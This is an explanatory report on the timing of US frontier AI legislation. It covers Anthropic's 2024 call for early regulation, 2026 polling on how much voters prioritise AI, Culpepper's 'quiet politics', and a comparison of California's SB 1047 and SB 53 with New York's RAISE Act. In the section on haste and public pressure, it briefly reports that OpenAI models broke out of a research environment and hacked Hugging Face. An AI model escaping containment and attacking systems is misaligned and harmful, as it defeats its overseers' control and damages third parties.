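# Public Attention to AI Risk and the Timing of AI Legislation

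## What is the argument for passing AI laws before an incident?

Lawmakers in the United States began to legislate regularly on artificial intelligence (AI) after ChatGPT was released in 2022. Lawmakers, AI companies and their critics have since disagreed about what a law on the most capable systems should contain and when to pass it. Some argue that legislatures should act before an AI system causes a disaster, because they will legislate badly afterwards. Others reply that a law passed before anyone knows what the disaster looks like will probably target the wrong thing. Public opinion matters to both positions because elected legislators tend to act on issues that voters care about.

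Polls on AI can measure either concern or salience. Concern is the share of people who say, when asked, that AI is risky or worries them. Salience is how much weight people give an issue relative to others. People can have strong views on an issue with low salience. For example, most people have an opinion on changing the clocks twice a year, and some feel strongly about it, but almost nobody chooses a candidate because of it. Until 2026, AI was in much the same position, with wide concern and low salience.

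"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. An "incident" here means a publicly known event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. The event must be publicly known because voters and legislators cannot respond to a near-disaster that a company keeps secret.

### The argument in steps

1. Few voters rank AI among the issues that matter most to them, so companies and legislators feel little pressure to act. Polls that ask people to rank issues bear on this, and so do cases in which politicians blocked a popular AI bill and paid nothing for it. Strong AI laws that passed while voters were looking elsewhere would count against it.
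2. An incident raises salience suddenly. The evidence to look for is a jump in the polls between the weeks before an event and the weeks after, one that other news cannot explain. If salience climbs slowly instead, on the back of jobs or electricity bills, or if incidents come and go without moving the polls, this step fails.
3. Legislatures write worse laws at such moments than they do in calmer times. A list of notorious crisis laws proves little here, because ordinary laws fail too. The claim needs a comparison between the two kinds on the same measures, such as cost, later repeal or amendment, and harm prevented. It also needs a definition of "worse" that does not depend on who is judging: a strict law may be bad for a company and good for everyone else.
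4. Legislatures should therefore pass AI laws earlier, while attention is still low. Support for this would have to come from early laws that did better than later ones on the same subject. It would lose its point if an incident brought a bad law anyway, on top of the early one.

One objection is that legislators who act early have less evidence to work with, so the flaws of laws passed in a crisis don't show that early laws are better. Researchers could test this objection by comparing the duties in an early AI law with the harms that occurred in the years after it passed.

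Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a long-standing advocate of AI regulation, accepts much of this objection. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that in 2023 and 2024 there was a "high risk" that legislation written ahead of time would be ineffective, with companies spending effort on pointless compliance while the law missed the main sources of danger. He drew on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary rules. When the company set a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, he wrote, it was very likely that unimportant items would take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. A company can rewrite its policy in a few weeks, but amending a statute takes much longer.

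The first step of the argument also makes its recommendation hard to carry out. If legislators have no reason to act while public attention is low, they are unlikely to pass AI laws then. Advocates of early laws need some other source of pressure, such as a committed governor, a group of experts or a company willing to lobby for rules on itself.

### Anthropic's statement of October 2024

In *The case for targeted regulation*, published at the end of October 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, urged governments to act within eighteen months. It warned that the "window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast" and that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that would hamper progress and still fail to prevent the risks.

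Anthropic based the deadline on how fast AI was improving. On SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, the best model it listed solved 1.96% in October 2023 and 49% a year later. On the hardest section of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top score rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Anthropic conceded that frontier models still gave a would-be weapon-maker only slightly more help than existing software and the internet, but said this margin was growing rapidly. About a year earlier, the company had forecast real risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse within two to three years, or between late 2025 and late 2026, a period that included the end of the eighteen months.

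Anthropic based its case for urgency on AI capabilities and did not discuss how much attention voters pay to AI risk, so the first two steps of the argument come from elsewhere. The company asserted that late laws are worse and recommended early ones, but it gave no example of the knee-jerk regulation it warned about.

For the content of a law, Anthropic offered its own Responsible Scaling Policy as a prototype. Under that policy, which dates from September 2023, the company must apply stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability, and not before. From it Anthropic drew three elements for legislation:

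- Transparency. Companies should have to publish a policy of this kind, along with risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and someone should be able to check that what they publish is accurate.
- Incentives for good practice, since a company could comply with a transparency rule by publishing a very weak policy. Regulators might name the threats that a policy has to address and leave the details to the companies, or they might set standards for the policy itself. Anthropic said that it was uncertain about the exact mechanism.
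- Simplicity. Rules should be "as surgical as possible", because needless burdens would discredit the rules that matter.

Anthropic preferred a federal law, which would be uniform across the country, could draw on the government's knowledge of bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and could pre-empt (override) state law. But the company doubted that Congress would move fast enough and proposed state laws as a backstop.

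Anthropic wanted a law within a year and a half, but did not yet know how the law should make companies behave well, as opposed to making them disclose how they behave. This uncertainty lends some weight to the counterargument, since it comes from an advocate of early legislation. Anthropic therefore asked for disclosure, which required the least foresight, and wanted to keep the rest of the law flexible.

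### Who gains from an early law

Anthropic is not a neutral party, because it sells the technology in question. Its business has grown greatly since it published the statement. The prospectus for its stock-market listing shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the company's expected value above $1 trillion.

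Critics say that such a company wants rules because it can afford to comply with them and others cannot. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture means that a firm bends regulation to its own advantage. *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes the economic argument that regulation would benefit only Anthropic and other rich incumbents, which can meet requirements that keep new entrants out.

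Amodei's reply relied on SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) pointed out that the bill exempted any company with annual revenue below $500 million, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. In August 2026 he went further and claimed that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and favour smaller competitors. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, sided mostly with Amodei. He granted that big restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to bear than small ones do, but noted that San Francisco still has more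 than 3,000 restaurants.

The exemption is a fair answer to the concern about startups, but it does less to answer the suspicion that the bill puts Anthropic's large rivals at a disadvantage. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it noted that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Such a law requires little change from Anthropic but more from any large competitor that has been doing less. However, large business and technology groups opposed the bill, and Anthropic was the first large AI company to support it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. This suggests that most incumbents did not see the bill as benefiting them.

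The charge is stronger against what Anthropic has requested since then. In June 2026 Amodei proposed requiring a qualified third party to test models above a threshold of computing power, and giving the government the power to block their release. Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for long queues. Testing and approval cost far more than publishing documents, and a company worth a trillion dollars can afford that more easily than a smaller competitor whose models are just above the threshold.

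A harsh law passed after a disaster would hurt Anthropic whether or not it served the public. That is a reason not to take the company's word that late laws are worse than early ones, though the claim could still be true.

### When the eighteen months ended

Eighteen months after the end of October 2024, at the end of April 2026, the United States had no federal frontier AI law. According to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), published that April, Congress had paid close attention to AI for several years without enacting a comprehensive framework. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list that the law firm updated on 4 May, included only one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That act deals with intimate images posted without consent, not the risks that Anthropic had described.

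A bipartisan draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years appeared on 4 June, five weeks after the deadline, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. The act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress had still not passed it at the start of December, when Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) described states moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation.

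State legislation, the backstop, did better. California passed SB 53 in 2025, after Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of academics and industry experts for advice. Amodei also lists New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency laws Anthropic helped pass. These laws require most of the disclosure Anthropic wanted but include little else it wanted. They are also evidence against a strong version of the argument's first step, since states passed them while most voters were focused on other issues.

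By Anthropic's account, the forecast behind the deadline held up. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the risks were "clearly here", and his main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, in a proposal described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The prediction about knee-jerk regulation could not yet be judged seven months after the deadline, because Congress had passed no frontier AI law.

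### Haste, aftermath and public pressure

"Knee-jerk regulation" suggests a law that legislators drafted in a hurry and passed because of a recent disaster and pressure from voters. These three features often occur together, but a law can have any one of them without the others.

Public pressure can build without a disaster. In November 2026, American voters passed over 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The public complained about energy, costs and the environment, and no single event prompted the complaints.

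Lawmakers can also be slow to act after an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. More than four months later, Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act, partly to widen its rules on reporting incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Legislatures also rush bills through at the end of a session when there is no emergency, and governments can improvise without passing a law. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, another of Anthropic's models. Two policy analysts, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, objected to the "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export-control powers, in a post quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*. People make the same complaint about laws passed in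 a crisis, but in this case Congress hadn't passed one.

The remedy depends on whether the main problem with legislating after an incident is haste or a narrow focus on that incident. If it is haste, legislators can draft a good bill now, hold hearings on it and keep it ready, and it hardly matters whether they pass it before an incident or the week after. Members of a new House caucus on AI safety have a similar plan. They intend to use contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out the causes of AI failures quickly and inform Congress's response. If the problem is that legislators focus on the details of the latest event and forget every other risk, a ready draft helps less, because they will rewrite it around whatever has just gone wrong. They can only avoid this by passing the law before the incident.

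Blaming public pressure for bad laws creates a bigger problem for the argument, because the argument starts from the complaint that there is too little public pressure. Someone who thinks legislators ignore AI because voters do, but legislate badly once voters care, has to explain how much public concern would be about right. Amodei no longer seems to regard pressure as the danger. In his June 2026 essay, he listed a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI among the reasons policymakers had become unusually open to forward-looking laws, though he also worried that the backlash might descend into "formless anger and violence".

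## How much attention does the public pay to AI risk?

In polls taken between December 2025 and the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, few Americans named AI as their most important issue. Yet just over half of the people who voted said that data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, had been a crucial or major factor in their choice. The results differ because pollsters asked different kinds of question, and each kind measures only some forms of salience.

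### Four ways to measure salience

Pollsters can ask people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Nobody suggests an answer, so a person who mentions AI must already have it in mind. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) lists the answers for each month from January to July 2026, and they change quickly in response to events. The share of people naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 8% in April, after the United States went to war with Iran, and fell back to 3% by July. But an open question misses problems that people take seriously and would rank third or fourth.

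The results also depend on how pollsters sort the answers and how many they allow. A person who complains that AI is taking jobs may end up under "Unemployment/Jobs", and a person who blames a data centre for high electricity bills may end up under the cost of living. In *2026: The Public's Priorities and Expectations* (2025), a survey by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, people could list up to five problems for the government to work on, and 44% mentioned immigration. A month later, only 10% mentioned it to Gallup, which asks for the most important problem.

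A list of issues reminds people of ones they might have forgotten, but they can't choose an issue the pollster left off. AP's Voter Poll, a large survey of midterm voters, asked for the most important issue facing the country. *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (PBS News, 2026) reports that about 4 in 10 chose the economy and 3 in 10 the state of democracy. *Egyértelmű, miért bukott ekkorát Trump* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the full breakdown: economy 39%, democracy 32%, immigration 14%, health care 8%, foreign policy 4% and crime 3%. These add up to 100%, so AI was apparently not on the list, and we can't tell from this question how many voters would have chosen it.

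The format of a list also matters. In YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US*, people used to rate every issue and then choose among those they had rated equally important. Since June 2025 they have chosen directly from the full list. If AI's share changed around that date, the new format might be the reason.

Pollsters can also ask about each issue separately, such as whether it was "very important", or a "crucial" or "major" factor in someone's vote. This picks up issues that matter to people but aren't their top concern. It also makes nearly everything look important, because people can say yes to as many issues as they like. More than half of voters told the AP Voter Poll that government corruption was crucial to their vote for Congress, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*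 (2026). People polled after they vote may also give a reason they have since picked up from the news.

The most demanding method is to make people accept a trade-off. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests which political messages win support for Democrats, asked 6,594 people to choose between two government priorities. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits. The other was to encourage those companies to outcompete the rest of the world, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports that 58% chose the workers, 20% the companies, and 22% were unsure.

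We can infer little about salience from that result, because the technology companies, not the respondents, would bear the cost. A better test would be to ask people whether they would accept higher taxes, or vote for a candidate they disagreed with on inflation, to get an AI law. Trade-off questions are also easy to bias through wording, since few people will side with companies that "profit while eliminating jobs".

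### AI's share from December 2025 to November 2026

When AP-NORC interviewed 1,146 adults in early December 2025, AI was not among the ten problems they mentioned most. Taxes ranked tenth at 13%, so at most 13% mentioned AI.

Gallup has no category for AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which got 1% in April 2026 and less than 0.5% in the other six months from January to July. In the July sample of 1,200 adults, less than 0.5% is fewer than six people. Even if everyone in the "Unemployment/Jobs" category had been thinking of AI, the combined share would have been below 4%. Gallup finished the July interviews on the 19th, too early to catch much reaction to the hack of Hugging Face that month.

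Early in 2026, Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance, but found that its importance had grown more over the past year than any other issue's. The gain is less impressive because an issue near the bottom has more room to rise than one at the top. It is still the best evidence that salience was growing before the summer, because it compares AI's importance with what it was a year earlier.

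The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 6% put AI among their top two issues. The title overstates this result, since a voter who ranks inflation and health care above AI may still care a good deal about AI.

*JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, an article in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, reports that in the autumn the Pew Research Center asked voters an open question about what they most wanted to hear candidates for Congress discuss. Economic problems came first and ethics in government came second with 9%, so AI can have had at most 9%. The newspaper also mentions a September poll by Emerson in which AI regulation was among the leading influences on people's votes, along with the Iran war, jobs, tariffs, petrol prices and immigration.

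Pew also had voters rate issues one by one, in the survey of 5,062 adults behind Pew Research Center's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026). *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 44% of the 3,917 registered voters in the survey called AI very important to their vote, which placed it 11th out of 16 issues. AI's relative position was similar on Blue Rose Research's longer list, where about a quarter of the issues ranked below it, compared with somewhat under a third on Pew's.

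In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults taken in the last days before the US midterm elections, 42% of registered voters said that limiting the construction of data centres was very important or the most important issue, according to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026). 38% said the same about keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports. When voters had to name one top issue, 48% chose the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which left 13% for everything else.

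Two results from after the vote seem to contradict each other. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said data centres were either crucial to their vote for Congress (23%) or a major factor in it (33%), according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, the head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option" in his own data, at 1% of what drove people's votes. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes him without giving the sample size or question wording.

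The table lists these results by date, alongside the share for the economy or the cost of living where available from the same kind of question. The exit polls' figure in the last column comes from the AP Voter Poll, as reported in Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026).

| When | Source | Question | AI | Economy or cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
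| December 2025 | AP-NORC | Name up to five problems | 13% at most | 71% |
| January to July 2026 | Gallup | Name the most important problem | 1% at most (computers and technology) | 25% to 37% |
| May to June 2026 | Jain | Top two issues | 6% | – |
| Autumn 2026 | Kauno diena, on Pew's open question | Name what candidates should discuss | 9% at most | 29% |
| September to October 2026 | Hartig | Very important to your vote? | 44% | 84% |
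| 3 November 2026 | Nazzaro and Frazin; Boston 25 News | Crucial or major factor in your vote? | 56% (data centres) | about 90% |
| After the election | Mills, on Cygnal's poll | What drove your vote | 1% | – |

AI's share is low in polls that made people choose among issues, and many times higher in polls that let them rate each issue separately. Most of the increase between Gallup's July figure and the November exit poll comes from this change of question, not from growing attention to AI. Of the pollsters in the table, only Gallup repeated its question from month to month, and its results stayed flat until July. It is hard to tell from the other polls whether AI's salience rose over the summer, because no two of them asked the same question.

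### How 56% and 1% can both be right

A voter might think that prices are far too high, that the government is corrupt and that her town should turn down a proposed data centre. In the exit poll, she calls the first two issues crucial and the data centre a major factor. If Cygnal asks what drove her vote, she says prices. Her honest answers to the two questions put her in the exit poll's 56% but not in Cygnal's 1%.

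The other exit-poll results suggest that many voters were like her. About half called the cost of living crucial and slightly more called corruption crucial, so most of the 23% who called data centres crucial probably had at least one other crucial issue. The economy also loses support when people can pick only one issue, but far less than AI does. In the AP Voter Poll, about 9 in 10 voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, but only 39% picked the economy as the most important issue. If Cygnal's figure is right, fewer than one in fifty of the voters who considered data centres a major or crucial factor put AI first.

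The higher figure, 56%, is modest for a question on which the cost of living got 90%, and journalists have overread it. According to the subheading of Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were "a top issue". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) more carefully describes data centres as a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. American broadcasters usually share their exit-poll data, so the CBS and NBC figures probably count as one finding.

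The 1% figure also doesn't rule out that AI affected the vote, since an issue that hardly anyone puts first can still sway a voter who is undecided between two candidates. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. AI did much better on that question, where it wasn't competing with inflation and corruption.

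CBS News found in the exit polls that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area, yet voted predominantly for Republican candidates. This is close to a real trade-off, and their party mattered more to them. The evidence is imperfect because some Republican candidates had also turned against data centres. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, once said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced a stop to new permits for data centres. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium on building them.

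Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won governorships that Republicans had long held in Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). CBS notes that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but the issue may not explain these victories. In the NBC poll, 76% of all voters opposed a data centre in their community. In a year when Democrats won nationally, most members of such a large group would have voted Democratic even if data centres had changed nobody's mind.

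Inflation is another obvious explanation. In the Texas Senate race, about three-quarters of voters who reported severe hardship from inflation chose the Democrat, according to Boston 25 News. The results in these states don't establish whether data centres mattered a little or quite a lot.

### The ballot measures on data centres

Local ballot measures let people vote on data centres without choosing between parties. Mills counts 41 local contests, of which the side opposed to development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have supported construction or made it easier. In the remaining contest, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement that would have affected data centres and other developments. Crowell & Moring's figure of "over 40" is therefore too high as a count of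 restrictions that voters approved, but about right as a count of the industry's defeats.

Winning 40 out of 41 is compatible with Cygnal's 1%, because a ballot measure is a yes-or-no vote on one subject, and someone already at the polling station can answer it with no extra effort. The result depends on which side people take, and hardly at all on how much the subject matters to them compared with inflation. Voters who kept out a data centre did give up whatever investment it would have brought to their town. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, warned against treating the local opposition as a national mandate, because parts of the country want economic development.

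The places that voted were not a random sample either. Most Americans had no such measure on their ballot, and local campaigns tend to form where someone has proposed to build. National polls suggest that opposition is nonetheless widespread. Besides the 76% in the NBC exit poll, a survey reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) found that 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions. Such agreement is unusual in a country as divided as the United States, and it may be why candidates of both parties took up the issue.

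### What people are worried about

Many more people worry about AI than treat it as a priority. About 6 in 10 midterm voters told the AP Voter Poll that AI will do more to hurt society than to help it, but only about a quarter called it a crucial factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News. In the March poll by Blue Rose Research, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI, and 77% were concerned that AI would eliminate whole industries faster than new ones could appear.

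Asking people about a concern can inflate how much of it they report. In the same poll, 56% were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job in the next year because of AI, while 52% were concerned about losing a job in that time for any reason. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the first figure should not be higher than the second. Mentioning AI seems to have prompted some people to express a worry they did not otherwise have.

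Small changes in wording also affect poll results. The firm found 44% of Americans optimistic about the "future development" of AI, but only 18% optimistic about its long-term impact on society. Polls that find majorities, even large ones, "concerned" about AI should therefore carry less weight than they often get.

Much of the concern is about everyday matters. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that data centres represent the fear of losing a job to AI, rising local energy prices and the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs". He campaigns for AI safety, so he would have had reason to mention extinction if voters had been thinking about it. Nazzaro and Frazin add that data centres are one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see.

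The focus groups that Mills describes gave similar results, along with some vaguer fears. Participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would lead to more surveillance. When Buchanan's team explained that data centres keep Netflix and satellite navigation running, people replied that those already worked fine. In Michigan, young union members told Mamo that they feared for the careers they were just starting. Mamo's impression was that voters felt the world was slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

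Opposition to data centres is therefore more than a dispute about water and electricity. CBS News reported that people's opinions on data centres in the exit poll were also correlated with their opinions on AI in general. Persily similarly argued that broader anxieties about AI shaped how people saw data centres, though he warned against dismissing the complaints about bills and water as irrational.

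Fear of catastrophe is also widespread, but it barely affects which issues people put first. In the poll that Jain reported, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 25% of voters thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. About two-thirds of the voters who made AI a top issue did not think extinction likely. These figures are rough, because the 2% amounts to some 60 people and rounding could shift it. But if fear of extinction were what made AI a priority, the gap between 7% and 5% should be much larger.

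For the argument about early laws, this means that public pressure in 2026 was mostly for measures other than frontier AI safety rules. A voter who wants lower electricity bills can get them from a rule about who pays for new power lines, and a worker who fears for his job can get help from a retraining programme. Neither measure requires a company to test a frontier model before releasing it. A moratorium on data centres would slow frontier AI only as a side effect, and a state could lift it once the power supply caught up.

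The polls also give some idea of how fast this could change. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's results with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI salient. Jain compared AI with abortion. He said that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it in 2022, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until afterward.

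Answers to AP-NORC's open question support the comparison. The share of Americans who named abortion or women's rights as a priority for the government rose from 2% in 2020 to 16% in December 2024, two and a half years after the Dobbs ruling. A year later it had fallen to 4%, though the ruling still stood.

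## How does low public attention weaken pressure on AI companies?

Industries often get the rules they want on subjects that few voters follow. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls this "quiet politics". His work is the best-developed support for the first step of the argument, that companies and legislators feel little pressure over AI while voters are thinking about other things.

### Quiet politics

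Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules determine how easily an outsider can buy a company against its managers' wishes. They affect who controls much of a country's economy, yet hardly anyone bases their vote on them. A review of the book, *Quiet politics* (2011), reports that business elites got the outcomes they favoured, even where elected officials or mass political parties wanted something else.

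Voters can follow only a few issues, and according to Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, they influence a government only when it thinks they are watching. A legislator who defies company managers over takeover rules, for example, therefore gains no votes, but the managers are sure to notice. The subject is also technical, so she needs advice, and many of the people who understand takeovers work for large companies. Legislatures often refer such questions to expert committees, and companies appoint many of the members. Journalists also rely on business people for explanations and quotes. By the time a bill comes to a vote, the legislator may sincerely agree with the industry because she has heard few other views.

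Companies can have this influence without making large donations. Culpepper attributed the managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, and he expressly ruled out campaign money as the main source.

Once voters care, the legislator has something to gain from opposing the industry, and expertise counts for less. For example, people feel able to judge whether executives earn too much without asking an expert. Swiss business groups were united against a popular initiative on executive pay and still lost. The book's closing chapter, published online as *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), summarizes the theory as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". An article in American Affairs cites similar evidence from the United States. Mark Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the Chamber of Commerce, a very large lobbying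 group, had taken a position, and found that it tended to lose unless the public was on its side.

Business sometimes wins even when public attention is high. Swiss business associations defeated an initiative on inheritance tax in a public campaign by persuading people that the tax would put small firms out of business. Other groups also benefit from quiet politics, including powerful Danish trade unions, which have used the same methods as business.

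AI meets most of the theory's conditions. Few voters made it a priority before 2026, the subject is technical, and the companies know more about their own models than any legislator does. But the theory works best when an industry is united, and AI companies disagree about regulation. Culpepper describes how, after the financial crisis, large British banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought for its own once it was clear that the government would impose structural reforms. A government can exploit such divisions even on an issue that few voters follow.

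### What news of a scandal does to public opinion

If quiet politics protects an industry, news coverage that makes voters care should weaken that protection. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested part of this idea in 2020 with online surveys in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The first survey recorded the backgrounds and opinions of 27,673 people, about 17,500 of whom returned for the main experiment.

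Each person read one mock news article based on real reporting. The control group read ordinary business news about a non-bank company, such as Office Depot in the United States. Five other groups read about a real scandal at a large national bank, which for Americans was Wells Fargo. One version gave only the facts. The others added the reaction of a left-wing party, the reaction of a right-wing party, an account of close ties between banks and their regulators, or the story of a single victim. Participants then rated their agreement with six statements about regulating banks, and the researchers combined their answers into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores showing more support for strict regulation.

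Each of the five scandal articles raised the average score by 0.10 to 0.13 points. This effect was small, at 13% to 17% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). It was slightly less than the difference associated with a one-point drop in trust in banks on a nine-point scale. A flattering article about a bank and its chief executive did not significantly lower the score.

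The effect was statistically significant in Australia, France, Germany and the United States, but not in Switzerland or the United Kingdom. In a follow-up experiment between August and October 2020, the researchers used a different bank and a different scandal in each country. The average effect fell to 0.06, and this time the United Kingdom showed an effect while Germany and the United States did not. The researchers attributed the German result to the particular article and the American one to the "fevered electoral climate" of September 2020.

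A real scandal produces hundreds of articles, so it could have a larger effect than the single article each participant read. But participants had to read that article, and many would have skipped it in ordinary life.

A more serious limitation for AI is that the experiment measured what people thought about regulation, not how much it mattered to them. Someone can come to favour stricter rules for banks and still vote on inflation. Public opinion of AI is already unfavourable. Two-thirds of midterm voters in the NBC exit poll said it would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But AI lacked salience as an issue. *Banklash* makes it plausible that a scandal would increase support for AI regulation, but it doesn't show that voters would then reward legislators for passing it.

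### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's SB 1047, written by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious attempt at an American law against catastrophic harm from frontier AI. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 over the objections of much of the technology industry. That vote departed from the simplest version of quiet politics, in which legislators defer to companies.

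Opponents of SB 1047 then had only to persuade Governor Gavin Newsom. Critics of the bill included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California called the bill "well intentioned but ill-informed" and urged Newsom to veto it. Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms* reported that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, wanted him to sign it. Politicians and people in the technology industry argued loudly about the bill, but few Californians were likely to base their vote on it.

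Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public. He also wrote that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". These statements are compatible if tests and trends in what models can do count as evidence of danger, but not if only a disaster would be convincing. Newsom didn't specify how much evidence would be enough. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

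Newsom's most specific objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the public would have a false sense of security. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing power, so this objection can't explain why he rejected one bill and accepted the other. The clearest difference between them is that SB 53 requires much less of the companies.

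The table compares SB 1047 and SB 53 with the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025. It draws mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (as passed, June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Yes, for developers that spend over $100 million on computing |
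| Put safeguards in place before training begins | Yes | No | No |
| Be able to shut the model down completely | Yes | No | No |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Report safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |

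Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would also have required an annual independent audit and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. The largest practical difference is that SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a model, whereas SB 53 allows the release as long as the company discloses the risks it found.

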